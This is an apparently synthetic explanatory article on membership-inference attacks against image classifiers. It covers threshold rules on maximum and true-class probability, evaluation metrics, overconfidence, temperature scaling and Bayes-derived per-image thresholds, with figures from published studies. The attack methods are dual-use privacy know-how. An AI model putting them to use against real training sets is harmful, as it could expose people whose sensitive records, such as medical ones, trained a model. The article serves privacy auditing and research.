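# Logit-Based and Max-Probability Membership-Inference Attacks on Image Classifiers

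## What the attacks read and how their success is measured

A membership-inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. With an image classifier, the record is a picture, and the attacker's evidence is whatever the classifier returns for that picture. In the late 2000s, geneticists showed that they could use published statistics to detect one person's DNA in a pooled sample. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Researchers and developers now run such attacks mostly on their own models, to test how much those models leak about their training data.

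### What a classifier returns

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. Its developers fit it to a training set of labelled images, then check it on a test set of images not used in training. CIFAR-10, the most common benchmark in this literature, has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Membership experiments often divide it differently because they need many images from outside the training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept another 25,000 for comparison. The classifier under attack is the target model, the images in its training set are members, and all other images are non-members.

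The last layer of the network computes one real number for each class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier with the three classes cat, dog and horse produces the logits (6, 2, 1). The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5, so the probabilities are about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. The maximum class probability is 0.976 and the predicted label is "cat".

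The true-class probability, p, is the softmax output for the correct label. Suppose a classifier assigns 0.976 to "cat" and 0.018 to "dog". Then p is 0.976 if the picture shows a cat and 0.018 if it shows a dog, but the maximum class probability is 0.976 in both cases. An attack that reads only the maximum therefore cannot distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy, which for one image is −log p, where p is the true-class probability (logarithms here are natural). In the example, the loss is about 0.025 if the true class is cat and 4.02 if it is dog. Since p = exp(−loss), the loss and p contain the same information on different scales.

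The stronger attacks use a third scale, the logit-scaled confidence log(p/(1−p)), which is about 3.69 for the cat. Because the softmax denominators cancel, it equals the correct class's logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of the other logits: 6 − log(e² + e¹) = 6 − 2.31 = 3.69. This scale spreads out probabilities near 1, so 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 become 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2. Carlini and colleagues also found that the logit-scaled confidence roughly follows a bell curve across repeatedly trained models, and their likelihood-ratio attack relies on this property.

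### The membership game

Researchers state the attacker's task as a game. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, gave the version that most later work adapts:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some population of images and trains the target model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin, out of the attacker's sight.
3. On one side of the coin the challenger picks an image from the training set, and on the other a fresh image from the population.
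4. The attacker receives the image, its correct label and access to the model, and guesses which way the coin fell.

The versions differ slightly in the third step. Yeom and colleagues draw the fresh image from the whole population, so it is occasionally a member, whereas Carlini and colleagues exclude members. Yeom and colleagues wanted to prevent an attacker from gaining a small advantage by knowing which images are likely to be sampled, without learning anything from the model. When the population is large, the fresh image is so rarely a member that the choice hardly affects the results.

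The attacker in the game usually has black-box access, which means they can submit images and read the outputs but cannot inspect the weights. *SoK* (2022), a survey of privacy games in machine learning, models this as an oracle that takes an input and returns only the model's output on it. The amount of information in that output varies. Some services return a probability for every class, some only the top probability, and some only a label. Full, unrounded probabilities are almost as useful to an attacker as the logits, because they determine the logits up to a constant added to every logit. For example, the logits (16, 12, 11) and (6, 2, 1) give the same softmax probabilities. The logit-scaled confidence does not depend on this constant.

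The attacker uses the target's outputs to compute a score, such as the maximum class probability or the negative loss, and declares the image a member if the score exceeds a threshold. More elaborate attacks also use shadow models, an idea introduced by Shokri and colleagues. These are classifiers that the attacker trains to imitate the target, using data whose membership the attacker knows. The shadow models' outputs on members and non-members of their own training sets give the attacker labelled examples of the difference to look for in the target's outputs.

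### Why members stand out, and when it matters

Training pushes the true-class probability of every member towards 1, but it raises a non-member's only to the extent that the non-member resembles the members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with a conventional recipe had a mean loss of 0.0032 on training images and 0.2272 on test images, a ratio of 71. Taking exp(−loss) of these means gives typical true-class probabilities of about 0.997 and 0.80. The generalisation gap, training accuracy minus test accuracy, was only 6.31 percentage points (99.94% against 93.63%). A classifier can therefore be nearly as accurate on new images as on its training images and still be markedly less confident about them.

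A few non-members that the model confidently misclassifies can greatly raise the mean loss for non-members, while many others are easy pictures on which p is also close to 1. A very low p is therefore good evidence that an image is a non-member, but a very high p is much weaker evidence that it is a member.

The usual explanation for why the attacks work is overfitting, which means that a model performs much better on its training data than on new data. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to give an attacker some success. They also showed that it is not necessary, by deliberately altering a training algorithm so that its models reveal membership through their outputs but generalise almost as well as before.

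Whether membership is worth hiding depends on the training set. Revealing that a photograph of a frog is in CIFAR-10 harms nobody. The standard example of harm is a hospital that trains a model only on patients with a certain disease. As Shokri and colleagues point out, learning that someone's record was in that training set reveals that the person has the disease.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that this danger is overstated. They consider an attacker who tries to deduce a confidential attribute from membership. If the training set covers only part of a population, someone outside the set may fit the same description, so the target can plausibly deny being in it. If the set covers everyone, membership is not a secret. This argument works well against an attacker who has only a partial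 description of the target. It is weaker in the game above, where the attacker holds the exact image, and weakest when every member shares the sensitive condition, a case that Jebreel and colleagues themselves list as a possible violation. Their demand for near-certainty still applies there, because a patient can plausibly deny a guess that is right only six times in ten. The common measures of success differ in whether they account for this.

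### Measuring success

The attack flags an image as a member if its score is above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for all thresholds, and random guessing gives a diagonal line. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

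Attack accuracy is the share of correct guesses, normally on a balanced set with as many members as non-members. The attack is right on a fraction TPR of the members and a fraction 1 − FPR of the non-members, and each group is half of the set, so

accuracy = ½ · TPR + ½ · (1 − FPR) = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

An attack's advantage is TPR − FPR. On a set with equal numbers of members and non-members, accuracy = (1 + advantage)/2 when both are measured at the same threshold, so random guessing has an accuracy of 50% and an advantage of zero. Papers often report the advantage at the threshold where it is largest, which is the greatest vertical distance between the ROC curve and the diagonal. The conversion can fail on an unbalanced set. With one member for every nine non-members, an attacker who always answers "non-member" has an accuracy of 90% but an advantage of zero.

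*Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Kim, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports that an attack thresholding the maximum class probability reached 59.4% accuracy against an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier. This corresponds to an advantage of 2 × 0.594 − 1 = 0.188. An attack with a TPR of 18.8% and no false positives would have this advantage, and so would one with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 81.2%. The first could identify members with confidence, while the second could only rule out some non-members.

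In a hypothetical test, two attacks score 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Attack A recognises 2,000 of the members and scores them above all other images. Attack B recognises 2,000 of the non-members and scores them below all other images. Both attacks score the remaining images at random.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR at the best threshold | 20% and 0% | 100% and 80% |
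| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Advantage | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | about 20.1% | about 0.13% |

The last row comes from allowing each attack ten false alarms, or one per thousand non-members. Attack A flags its 2,000 certain members and about eight more by luck. Attack B draws at random from a mixture of 10,000 members and 8,000 non-members, so it flags only 12 or 13 members along with its ten false alarms. Attack A therefore flags about 160 times as many members as Attack B, even though the two have the same accuracy, advantage and AUC.

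For this reason, Carlini and colleagues made TPR at a low FPR the standard measure. Real attacks can closely resemble Attack B. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a simple threshold on the loss was 59.4% accurate, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR was 0.0%, below the 0.1% that random guessing would achieve. An older attack that made confident guesses only about unusual images was only 53.5% accurate, but its TPR at the same FPR was 2.2%.

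A weakness of this measure is that it depends on very few images. With 25,000 non-members, 0.1% FPR means 25 false alarms. At 0.001%, another level that Carlini and colleagues report, the limit for a single target model is a quarter of a false alarm, so the attack must make none. An evaluator who knows the members can also choose the threshold from the ROC curve afterwards, while a real attacker has to choose it beforehand.

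The right measure of success depends on which error is more serious. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends focusing on low false-positive rates where a false accusation is the more serious error, and using balanced accuracy where both errors are about equally serious. For jobs such as copyright enforcement, where missing a member is worse, it proposes measuring the share of non-members an attack can rule out while missing hardly any members. Attack B would do well on that test, since it rules out 2,000 non-members without missing any members.

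None of these measures says how likely it is that a flagged image really is a member. That quantity is the positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, and it depends on how common members are among the images the attacker tries. Write π for their share. Out of N images the attack correctly flags π · N · TPR members and wrongly flags (1 − π) · N · FPR non-members. Bayes' formula follows:

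PPV = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The odds that an image is a member are π to 1 − π before the attack, and flagging it as a member multiplies those odds by TPR/FPR. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) argued in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* that the even odds of the coin-flip game are seldom realistic. Their example is an epidemic in which the training set consists of patients admitted to a hospital and the non-members are the rest of the city. In a theoretical case with 100 non-members for every member and an FPR of 1%, they show that the advantage can be as high as 0.98 while the PPV is only about one half.

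Both invented attacks have a 0.1% FPR. When half the candidates are members, 99.5% of the candidates Attack A flags are members, compared with about 56% for Attack B. When only 1% of candidates are members, these figures fall to about 67% and 1.2%.

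## Thresholding the maximum class probability

The simplest attack on a classifier's probabilities flags an image as a member if the largest of them is high enough:

member if maxᵢ pᵢ ≥ t

In *ML-Leaks* (2018), Salem, Zhang and colleagues proposed this rule for an attacker with very little information. The attacker sends the image to the target model once and compares the top probability with the threshold t. This requires no shadow model and works without the image's correct label, which can be hard to obtain in biomedical settings.

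### Three related rules

An attacker who knows the correct label y can threshold the true-class probability p instead, and flag the image if p ≥ t. Since the cross-entropy loss is −log p, this is the same as flagging images whose loss is at most −log t.

A third rule uses the entropy of the whole set of probabilities and flags the image if it is low:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and largest when every class has the same share. Like the maximum, it ignores the correct label. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, corrected this with a modified entropy:

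M = −(1 − p) log p − Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ log(1 − pᵢ)

It falls as the probability of the correct class increases and rises as the probability of any wrong class increases. It is zero when the model assigns probability 1 to the correct class and infinite when the model assigns probability 1 to a wrong class.

The earlier example, in which the classifier assigns 0.976 to "cat", shows how the rules come apart.

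| Score | Picture shows a cat | Picture shows a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| True-class probability | 0.976 | 0.018 |
| Entropy | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Modified entropy | 0.001 | 7.57 |

With a threshold of 0.92, the maximum-probability rule flags both pictures as training images, while the true-class rule flags only the cat. The true-class rule is very likely right about the dog, because the classifier mislabels that picture, and a fully trained classifier makes almost no mistakes on its own training images.

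Papers use "confidence" attack for both the true-class rule and the maximum-probability rule, which makes their results hard to compare. Song and Mittal mean the true-class probability. Kim and colleagues cite them, but give a formula that uses the maximum. Yet some of Kim and colleagues' results look more like those of a true-class rule. Against an ordinarily trained classifier of retinal photographs, their confidence and modified-entropy attacks both reached 73.4% accuracy, while plain entropy reached 68.5%. A maximum-probability rule would normally land close to plain entropy. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the maximum-probability and entropy rules against four image classifiers, and their AUCs never differed by more than about one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 the ambiguity hardly matters,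 since Kim and colleagues' three attacks reached 59.4%, 59.5% and 59.1%.

### Choosing the threshold

Salem and colleagues tried fixed thresholds such as 0.5 and found none that worked on all their datasets. They then queried the target model with 1,000 images of random pixels, which are almost certainly non-members, and set t so that 10% of the resulting maximum probabilities exceeded it. This worked well on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, because the model's outputs on noise were similar to its outputs on real non-members. It worked poorly on some other datasets.

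An attacker with suitable data can train a shadow model and pick the threshold that best separates its members from its non-members. Song and Mittal did this separately for each class, since a model may be more confident about some classes than others. On a dataset of hospital records, separate thresholds raised the accuracy of the true-class rule from 64.7% to 67.8%. Carlini and colleagues found no such accuracy gain on image data and no gain at low false-positive rates, although AUC rose by 2% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

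Kim and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker, who already knows the membership of half the training and test images. This attacker fits the threshold on that half and attacks the rest. The threshold is typically near 0.92.

These attackers usually choose the most accurate threshold, which on a balanced set is the one where TPR − FPR is largest. This criterion doesn't keep the FPR low. For example, they would prefer a lower threshold that correctly flags another 10% of members even if it also wrongly flags another 9% of non-members.

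### The correctness baseline

An even cruder attack flags every image that the target model classifies correctly. It needs the correct label and the predicted label, but no probabilities. Its TPR is the share of members the model gets right, which is the training accuracy. Its FPR is the share of non-members the model gets right, which is the test accuracy. Therefore

advantage = TPR − FPR = training accuracy − test accuracy = g

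where g is the generalisation gap. On a balanced set the attack's accuracy is (1 + g)/2. A classifier with 100% training accuracy and 83% test accuracy should give 58.5%, and Song and Mittal measured exactly that on such a CIFAR-100 model.

The baseline shows that hiding or rounding probabilities cannot bring the leak below g as long as the model still returns its predicted label. However, the baseline is useless for identifying individual members, because it wrongly flags 96% of non-members when the classifier has 96% test accuracy.

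Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, used this baseline to judge the attacks known at the time. They tested seven attacks on five datasets, with five network designs each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and trained 50 shadow models for the attacks that needed them. They define advantage as accuracy minus one half, so the table shows twice their figures, which equals TPR − FPR. Texas-100 contains hospital records, Purchase-100 shopping records, and MNIST handwritten digits.

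| Dataset | Gap | Baseline | Maximum probability | True-class probability | Best attack | Best ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.218 | 0.224 | 0.226 | 0.294 | 0.312 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.616 | 0.462 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 1.1 |
| Texas-100 | 0.280 | 0.286 | 0.250 | 0.382 | 0.382 | 1.3 |
| Purchase-100 | 0.190 | 0.202 | 0.232 | 0.290 | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| MNIST | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 2.0 |

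The true-class rule beat the maximum-probability rule on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, the maximum-probability rule did worse than the baseline because the classifiers misclassified nearly two-thirds of non-members, and that rule does not depend on whether a prediction is correct.

Li and colleagues concluded that, except on MNIST, no attack reached 1.5 times the baseline's advantage, and that none did significantly better than the baseline. The first claim holds for the dataset averages but not for every network. On one of their CIFAR-10 models, a VGG-16 network with a gap of 0.169, the best attack had an advantage of 0.324, 1.9 times the gap.

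### Better classifiers break the 1.5 limit

Kim and colleagues, who first posted their paper in 2023 and revised it in January 2026, attacked much more accurate classifiers. Those trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, reached 96.0% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80.3% on CIFAR-100. The confidence attack was 59.4% accurate on the first and 77.2% on the second, which gives advantages of 0.188 and 0.544. (The same table covers models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which were slightly easier to attack.)

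To compare these with the baseline, assume that both classifiers had 100% training accuracy. The gaps are then 0.040 and 0.197, and the ratios are

CIFAR-10: 0.188 / 0.040 = 4.7

CIFAR-100: 0.544 / 0.197 = 2.8

The assumption is conservative because a lower training accuracy would mean a smaller gap and a higher ratio. At 99%, for example, the CIFAR-10 ratio would be 6.3.

Song and Mittal's CIFAR-100 model, whose training accuracy is known, had already exceeded the limit in 2020. The true-class rule was 73.7% accurate on it, compared with 58.5% for the baseline. The next table orders results from four papers by the size of the gap. It shows Li and colleagues' best attack, Kim and colleagues' confidence attack, and a true-class or loss threshold for the other two papers.

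| Source and dataset | Test accuracy | Gap | Advantage | Advantage ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 36.6% | 0.618 | 0.664 | 1.1 |
| Carlini and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 77.6% | 0.218 | 0.312 | 1.4 |
| Kim and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 0.197 (assumed) | 0.544 | 2.8 |
| Song and Mittal, CIFAR-100 | 83.0% | 0.170 | 0.474 | 2.8 |
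| Carlini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 0.040 (assumed) | 0.188 | 4.7 |

The most likely explanation is the target models' low test accuracy. Li and colleagues trained on only 10,000 images, so their classifiers made many mistakes on non-members, and those mistakes account for most of the advantage any attack could achieve. An advantage also cannot exceed 1, so with a gap of 0.618 no attack could beat the baseline by more than a factor of about 1.6. As test accuracy rises, the baseline's advantage shrinks towards zero by definition, but members and non-members can still differ in confidence, which a probability threshold detects.

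Other differences between the experiments probably matter less. Kim and colleagues' attacker sets the threshold on real members of the target's training set, while Li and colleagues' attacker uses shadow models for the true-class rule. This should not account for a threefold difference, because there is only one number to fit. The network design does not explain the difference either. Kim and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test on two other designs trained with SGD, and their best attacks had at least 3.3 and 4.0 times the baseline's advantage.

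*Membership-Doctor* (2022), a benchmark of nine attacks on six datasets, likewise found that the level of overfitting alone does not determine whether attacks succeed. The generalisation gap is therefore a lower bound on membership leakage, and a simple threshold attack on an accurate classifier can find far more leakage than the gap indicates.

### Why one threshold fails at low false-positive rates

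These advantages are weak evidence that the attacker can be sure of any particular member. Carlini and colleagues tested a loss-threshold attack on CIFAR-10. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack most confidently labels members, 48% were members, slightly worse than chance. The attack was right about all of the 1% with the highest loss, which it labels non-members. At every FPR below 20%, its TPR was no better than random guessing.

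Members and non-members overlap because easy images score near 1 whether or not the model trained on them. An unusual photograph may score 0.99 from a model that trained on it and 0.7 from one that did not. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and found both kinds of image, as well as some whose loss stayed fairly high even when the model had trained on them. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes the same overlap between members and easy non-members.

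Suppose that half of all images are easy and score above 0.999 whether or not they are members. The other half are hard, and score 0.99 as members and 0.7 as non-members. A threshold of 0.99 flags every member and half of the non-members, for an advantage of 0.5 and an accuracy of 75%. To bring the FPR down to 0.1%, the attacker must raise the threshold above the scores of almost all the easy non-members. The attack then misses every hard member, and the hard images are the only ones whose scores depend on membership. The attacker can only guess among the easy images, so the TPR is also about 0.1%.

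The remedy is to give each image its own threshold, based on the scores it gets from models that were not trained on it. A better single t cannot fix the problem, because the images are ranked in the wrong order. Using the true-class probability instead of the maximum does not help either, since an easy non-member scores near 1 on both.

### False positives from overconfident networks

Modern networks make the problem worse because they are often overconfident, giving probabilities near 1 more often than their accuracy justifies. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) measured the effect under conditions generous to the attacker, who knew the membership of up to 80% of the images and trained classifiers on all the target's output probabilities. Against ResNet and DenseNet models, the FPR ranged from 64% to 87% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the CIFAR-10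 ResNet, the attack was 54.1% accurate and wrongly flagged 86.6% of non-members. Among the images this model classified correctly, mean confidence was 99.1% for members and 98.0% for non-members, and the attack was 51.8% accurate.

They also showed how such an FPR undermines precision. They ran one attack on a CIFAR-100 ResNet with different ratios of members to non-members, and its FPR stayed near 64%. The share of flagged images that were members was 87% with five members for every non-member, 58% with equal numbers, and 21% with five non-members for every member.

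This poor performance is partly due to the attack. Rezaei and Liu's trained attack classifiers were 66.7% accurate on a CIFAR-100 DenseNet from one developer's public collection. On a CIFAR-100 DenseNet from the same collection, Song and Mittal's plain threshold on the true-class probability reached 73.7%. Rezaei and Liu also say they could have lowered the FPR by accepting lower accuracy, but they found no attack that did well on both. On two pretrained ImageNet classifiers, their attacks were barely more accurate than random guessing, and the correctness baseline did better. Those classifiers had only about 88% training accuracy, so they had not fit their training data closely.

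Hintersdorf and colleagues tested the maximum-probability rule. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it correctly identified 92.3% of members but also flagged 44.8% of non-members as members. Against a dog-breed classifier, the figures were 84.0% and 39.0%. In the dog-breed test, the wrongly flagged non-members had a mean maximum probability of 0.9985, compared with 0.758 for the correctly rejected ones.

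They then tested the classifiers on images from other sources. The attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers flagged as members more than a third of the images in STL-10, a dataset with similar content. They also flagged many synthetic images from a generator that imitates the training data, so an attacker could produce unlimited false positives. Some models made confident predictions even on images of cats, house numbers and scrambled pixels. Setting the threshold with random images is therefore risky, since a network may respond to noise very differently than to real non-members.

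Hintersdorf and colleagues support these results with a theorem about networks that use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear in each. If an image's pixel values are multiplied by an ever larger constant, the image eventually stays within one region. The differences between its logits then grow linearly with the constant, and for almost every image the maximum probability tends to 1, so a score-based attack will classify it as a member. Real pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not explain false positives on ordinary images. In their tests, a network without ReLU had similar false-positive rates.

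They argue from this that overconfidence protects training data and that there may be no meaningful membership-inference attack. The second claim goes too far, because they tested only three attacks, none of which adjusts for how easy each image is. Unrelated images also matter little to an attacker who already holds a plausible candidate, though they matter much more to someone scanning a large collection for stolen training data or offering the result as evidence in court.

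*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) appears to take the opposite view, that attacks succeed because models are overconfident about their training images. The two positions are compatible, because high confidence about members helps the attacker, but members are harder to pick out when the model is also highly confident about non-members.

Hintersdorf and colleagues' test of label smoothing supports this reading. Label smoothing trains the model towards a target slightly below 1 for the correct class and shares the remainder among the classes. On the dog classifier, it raised test accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7% and narrowed the generalisation gap. It also lowered the model's confidence about non-members. The maximum-probability attack improved, with its FPR falling from 39.0% to 24.0% and its AUC rising from 0.781 to 0.856.

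### What temperature scaling changes

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With T = 10, the logits (6, 2, 1) give 0.439, 0.294 and 0.266, compared with 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007 at T = 1. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted label doesn't change.

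With three or more classes, raising the softmax temperature T can change how images rank by maximum probability, so the attacker cannot always compensate by lowering the threshold. For example, at T = 1 an image with logits (6, 2, 1) has a maximum probability of 0.976, and one with logits (6, 3, −10) has 0.953. At T = 10 the values are 0.439 and 0.515, so the second image ranks higher. At low temperatures the maximum probability depends mostly on the gap between the largest and second-largest logits, while at high temperatures the logits of all the other classes matter too.

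When Hintersdorf and colleagues applied a temperature of T = 10 to the trained dog classifier, the AUC of the maximum-probability attack fell from 0.781 to 0.698, and that of the entropy attack fell from 0.782 to 0.608. The AUC of a third attack, which uses a small neural network that takes the top three probabilities as input, rose slightly from 0.783 to 0.796. Scaling preserves the information in the full set of probabilities, because an attacker who receives all of them and knows T can recover the originals by raising each to the power T and dividing by the sum of the results.

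Developers normally use temperature scaling to make a classifier's probabilities match its accuracy, and they choose T accordingly. Setting T = 10 as a defence instead increased the average mismatch between the dog classifier's confidence and its accuracy from 25% to 51%.

Scaling cut the maximum-probability attack's advantage from 0.450 to 0.286. However, an attacker who sees only the top probability can still do better if they know the correct label, by ignoring the probabilities and flagging every correctly classified image as a member. This attack's advantage equals the classifier's generalisation gap, which was still 0.388 after scaling.

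## Using the model's loss as a pseudo-likelihood

*White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) uses Bayes' rule to derive a way for an attacker to set a separate threshold for each image. The derivation and the attacks based on it treat the classifier's output as a likelihood, although a classifier doesn't model images.

### What "pseudo-likelihood" means

A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data. For a labelled image, that would include the probability of the image itself, but a classifier only gives the probability of a label given the image, p(y | x, θ), where x is the image, y is its label and θ are the network's weights. Attackers use this probability, which equals exp(−loss), as if it were the likelihood of the whole labelled image. For example, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*,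 write the softmax output for the correct label as Pr(x | θ). "Pseudo-likelihood" here means an output used in this way, whereas in spatial statistics it means the product of each site's probability given the values at neighbouring sites.

The full probability of a labelled image is p(y | x, θ) · q(x), where q(x) measures how common the image is in the population. Using the loss leaves out q(x), but this does not matter when the attacker divides one model's value for an image by another model's value for the same image, because q(x) does not depend on the weights and cancels. The bigger problem is that Bayes' rule also needs the probability that training produces a particular set of weights, and nobody knows this for a real network.

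### The Bayes-optimal rule

Sablayrolles and colleagues start from a pool of labelled images, each of which enters the training set independently with probability λ. Write mᵢ = 1 if image zᵢ is a member and 0 if not, and ℓ(θ, zᵢ) for its loss under weights θ. They assume that training produces weights θ with probability

P(θ) ∝ exp(−(1/T) · Σᵢ mᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ))

so weights that fit the members well are more probable. The temperature T describes how random training is, and has nothing to do with the temperature scaling of softmax outputs. At T = 1 the formula is the ordinary Bayesian posterior with a uniform prior. As T approaches 0, training always ends at the weights with the lowest total loss.

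The derivation for one image z takes four steps:

1. Fix the membership of every other image, and let P₀(θ) be the distribution of weights after training on the other members alone.
2. Adding z to the training set multiplies P₀(θ) by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T). To make the probabilities sum to 1 again, divide by the average of exp(−ℓ(θ′, z)/T) over models θ′ drawn from P₀.
3. The target's weights are therefore more probable with z in the training set than without it by the factor exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T) / E₀[exp(−ℓ(θ′, z)/T)], where E₀ denotes that average.
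4. Define τ(z) = −T · log E₀[exp(−ℓ(θ′, z)/T)]. The logarithm of the factor is then (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z))/T, and Bayes' rule adds the log of the prior odds.

The result is

P(member) = σ( (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z))/T + log(λ/(1 − λ)) )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The attacker does not know who the other members are, so the complete rule averages this expression over the possibilities.

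The threshold τ(z) is a typical loss on the image for models not trained on it, so it measures the image's difficulty. An easy image has a low τ because almost any model classifies it confidently. If the target's loss equals τ, the attacker learns nothing and the membership probability stays at λ.

Suppose that T = 1, the prior odds are even, and the target's loss on an image is 0.05, which means a true-class probability of 0.951. If τ = 0.9, the membership probability is σ(0.85), or about 0.70. If τ = 0.1, it is σ(0.05), or about 0.51. The results differ because models that did not train on the image would give its label an average probability of 0.407 in the first case and 0.905 in the second. At T = 1 and even prior odds, the odds of membership are the target's probability divided by that average, which gives 0.951/0.407 = 2.34 and 0.951/0.905 = 1.05.

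The rule also limits what an attacker can learn about easy images. A loss cannot fall below zero, so at T = 1 an image with τ = 0.1 cannot have a membership probability above σ(0.1), about 0.52. A probability of 99% requires a τ of at least 4.6, which means that other models give the correct label a probability of at most about 0.01. When training is less random, T is lower and the same difference in loss is much stronger evidence. With the two thresholds held fixed, lowering T to 0.1 raises the probabilities in the example from 0.70 and 0.51 to 0.9998 and 0.62.

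### Whether access to the weights helps

The rule depends on the target's weights only through the loss. Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded that white-box access, which lets the attacker inspect the weights, asymptotically gives no advantage over black-box access to the loss. This conclusion requires that the probability of the weights dep ​end only on the total training loss and that the attacker can estimate τ well.

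An attacker who is uncertain about the other members does not necessarily need the model's weights. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) averages over the other members conditional on the target model, because the model's losses on other images are evidence about which of them it trained on. Under the assumed distribution, an attacker can get this evidence from extra queries.

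The assumption about the weights is much harder to justify. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) show in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that it fails for SGD. The exponential formula applies to a variant of SGD that adds carefully chosen Gaussian noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Ordinary SGD takes a finite number of fairly large steps, and its randomness comes from the choice of images in each batch.

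Suri and colleagues derived the distribution of the weights that ordinary SGD produces near a local minimum. This distribution depends on the training loss, but also on the distance to the minimum, the gradient and the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. The optimal score for an image therefore includes the gradient of its loss multiplied by the inverse of the Hessian, which an attacker who sees only probabilities cannot compute. The researchers' Inverse Hessian Attack uses this term, and in simple settings it outperformed both shadow-model attacks and earlier white-box attacks.

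So the claim that weights add nothing is false for SGD in general, but it is still unclear how much they help against a large image classifier. Suri and colleagues' derivation makes strong assumptions. It treats the loss as quadratic near the minimum and assumes that removing one image changes neither the curvature nor the minimum loss. They expect the second assumption to hold for typical images but not for outliers, which are often the easiest members to detect. The derivation also requires a nonzero training loss at the minimum, but modern classifiers often get very close to zero. Earlier experiments had found negligible gains from access to the weights.

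### The first attacks based on the rule

Nobody can compute the exact rule for a neural network, since it averages over every model that training might have produced. Sablayrolles and colleagues tried three approximations:

- MALT uses the same τ for every image. This is the loss threshold from the previous section.
- MAST estimates a separate τ for each image from shadow models.
- MATT compares the target's weights with those of a model trained without the image. It checks whether they differ in the direction in which a training step on that image would have moved them.

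MATT needs the model's weights, and it only works for simple models, because two neural networks can compute the same function with very different weights. On a logistic regression that separated trucks from boats in 400 CIFAR-10 images, MATT was 57.0% accurate, compared with 54.4% for MALT and 52.1% for the correctness baseline. With 6,000 images, the accuracies fell to 51.8%, 51.0% and 50.7%. MATT's lead over MALT is consistent with the paper's claim about white-box access, because MALT does not adjust for each image's difficulty, so it is far from the best black-box attack.

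For a small convolutional network trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, MALT was 77.1% accurate and MAST 77.6%. MAST used 30 shadow models, and each image was in the training data of about half of them. Sablayrolles and colleagues compared these results with the 73.9% that Shokri and colleagues had reported for their shadow-model attack, but did not rerun that attack on their own network.

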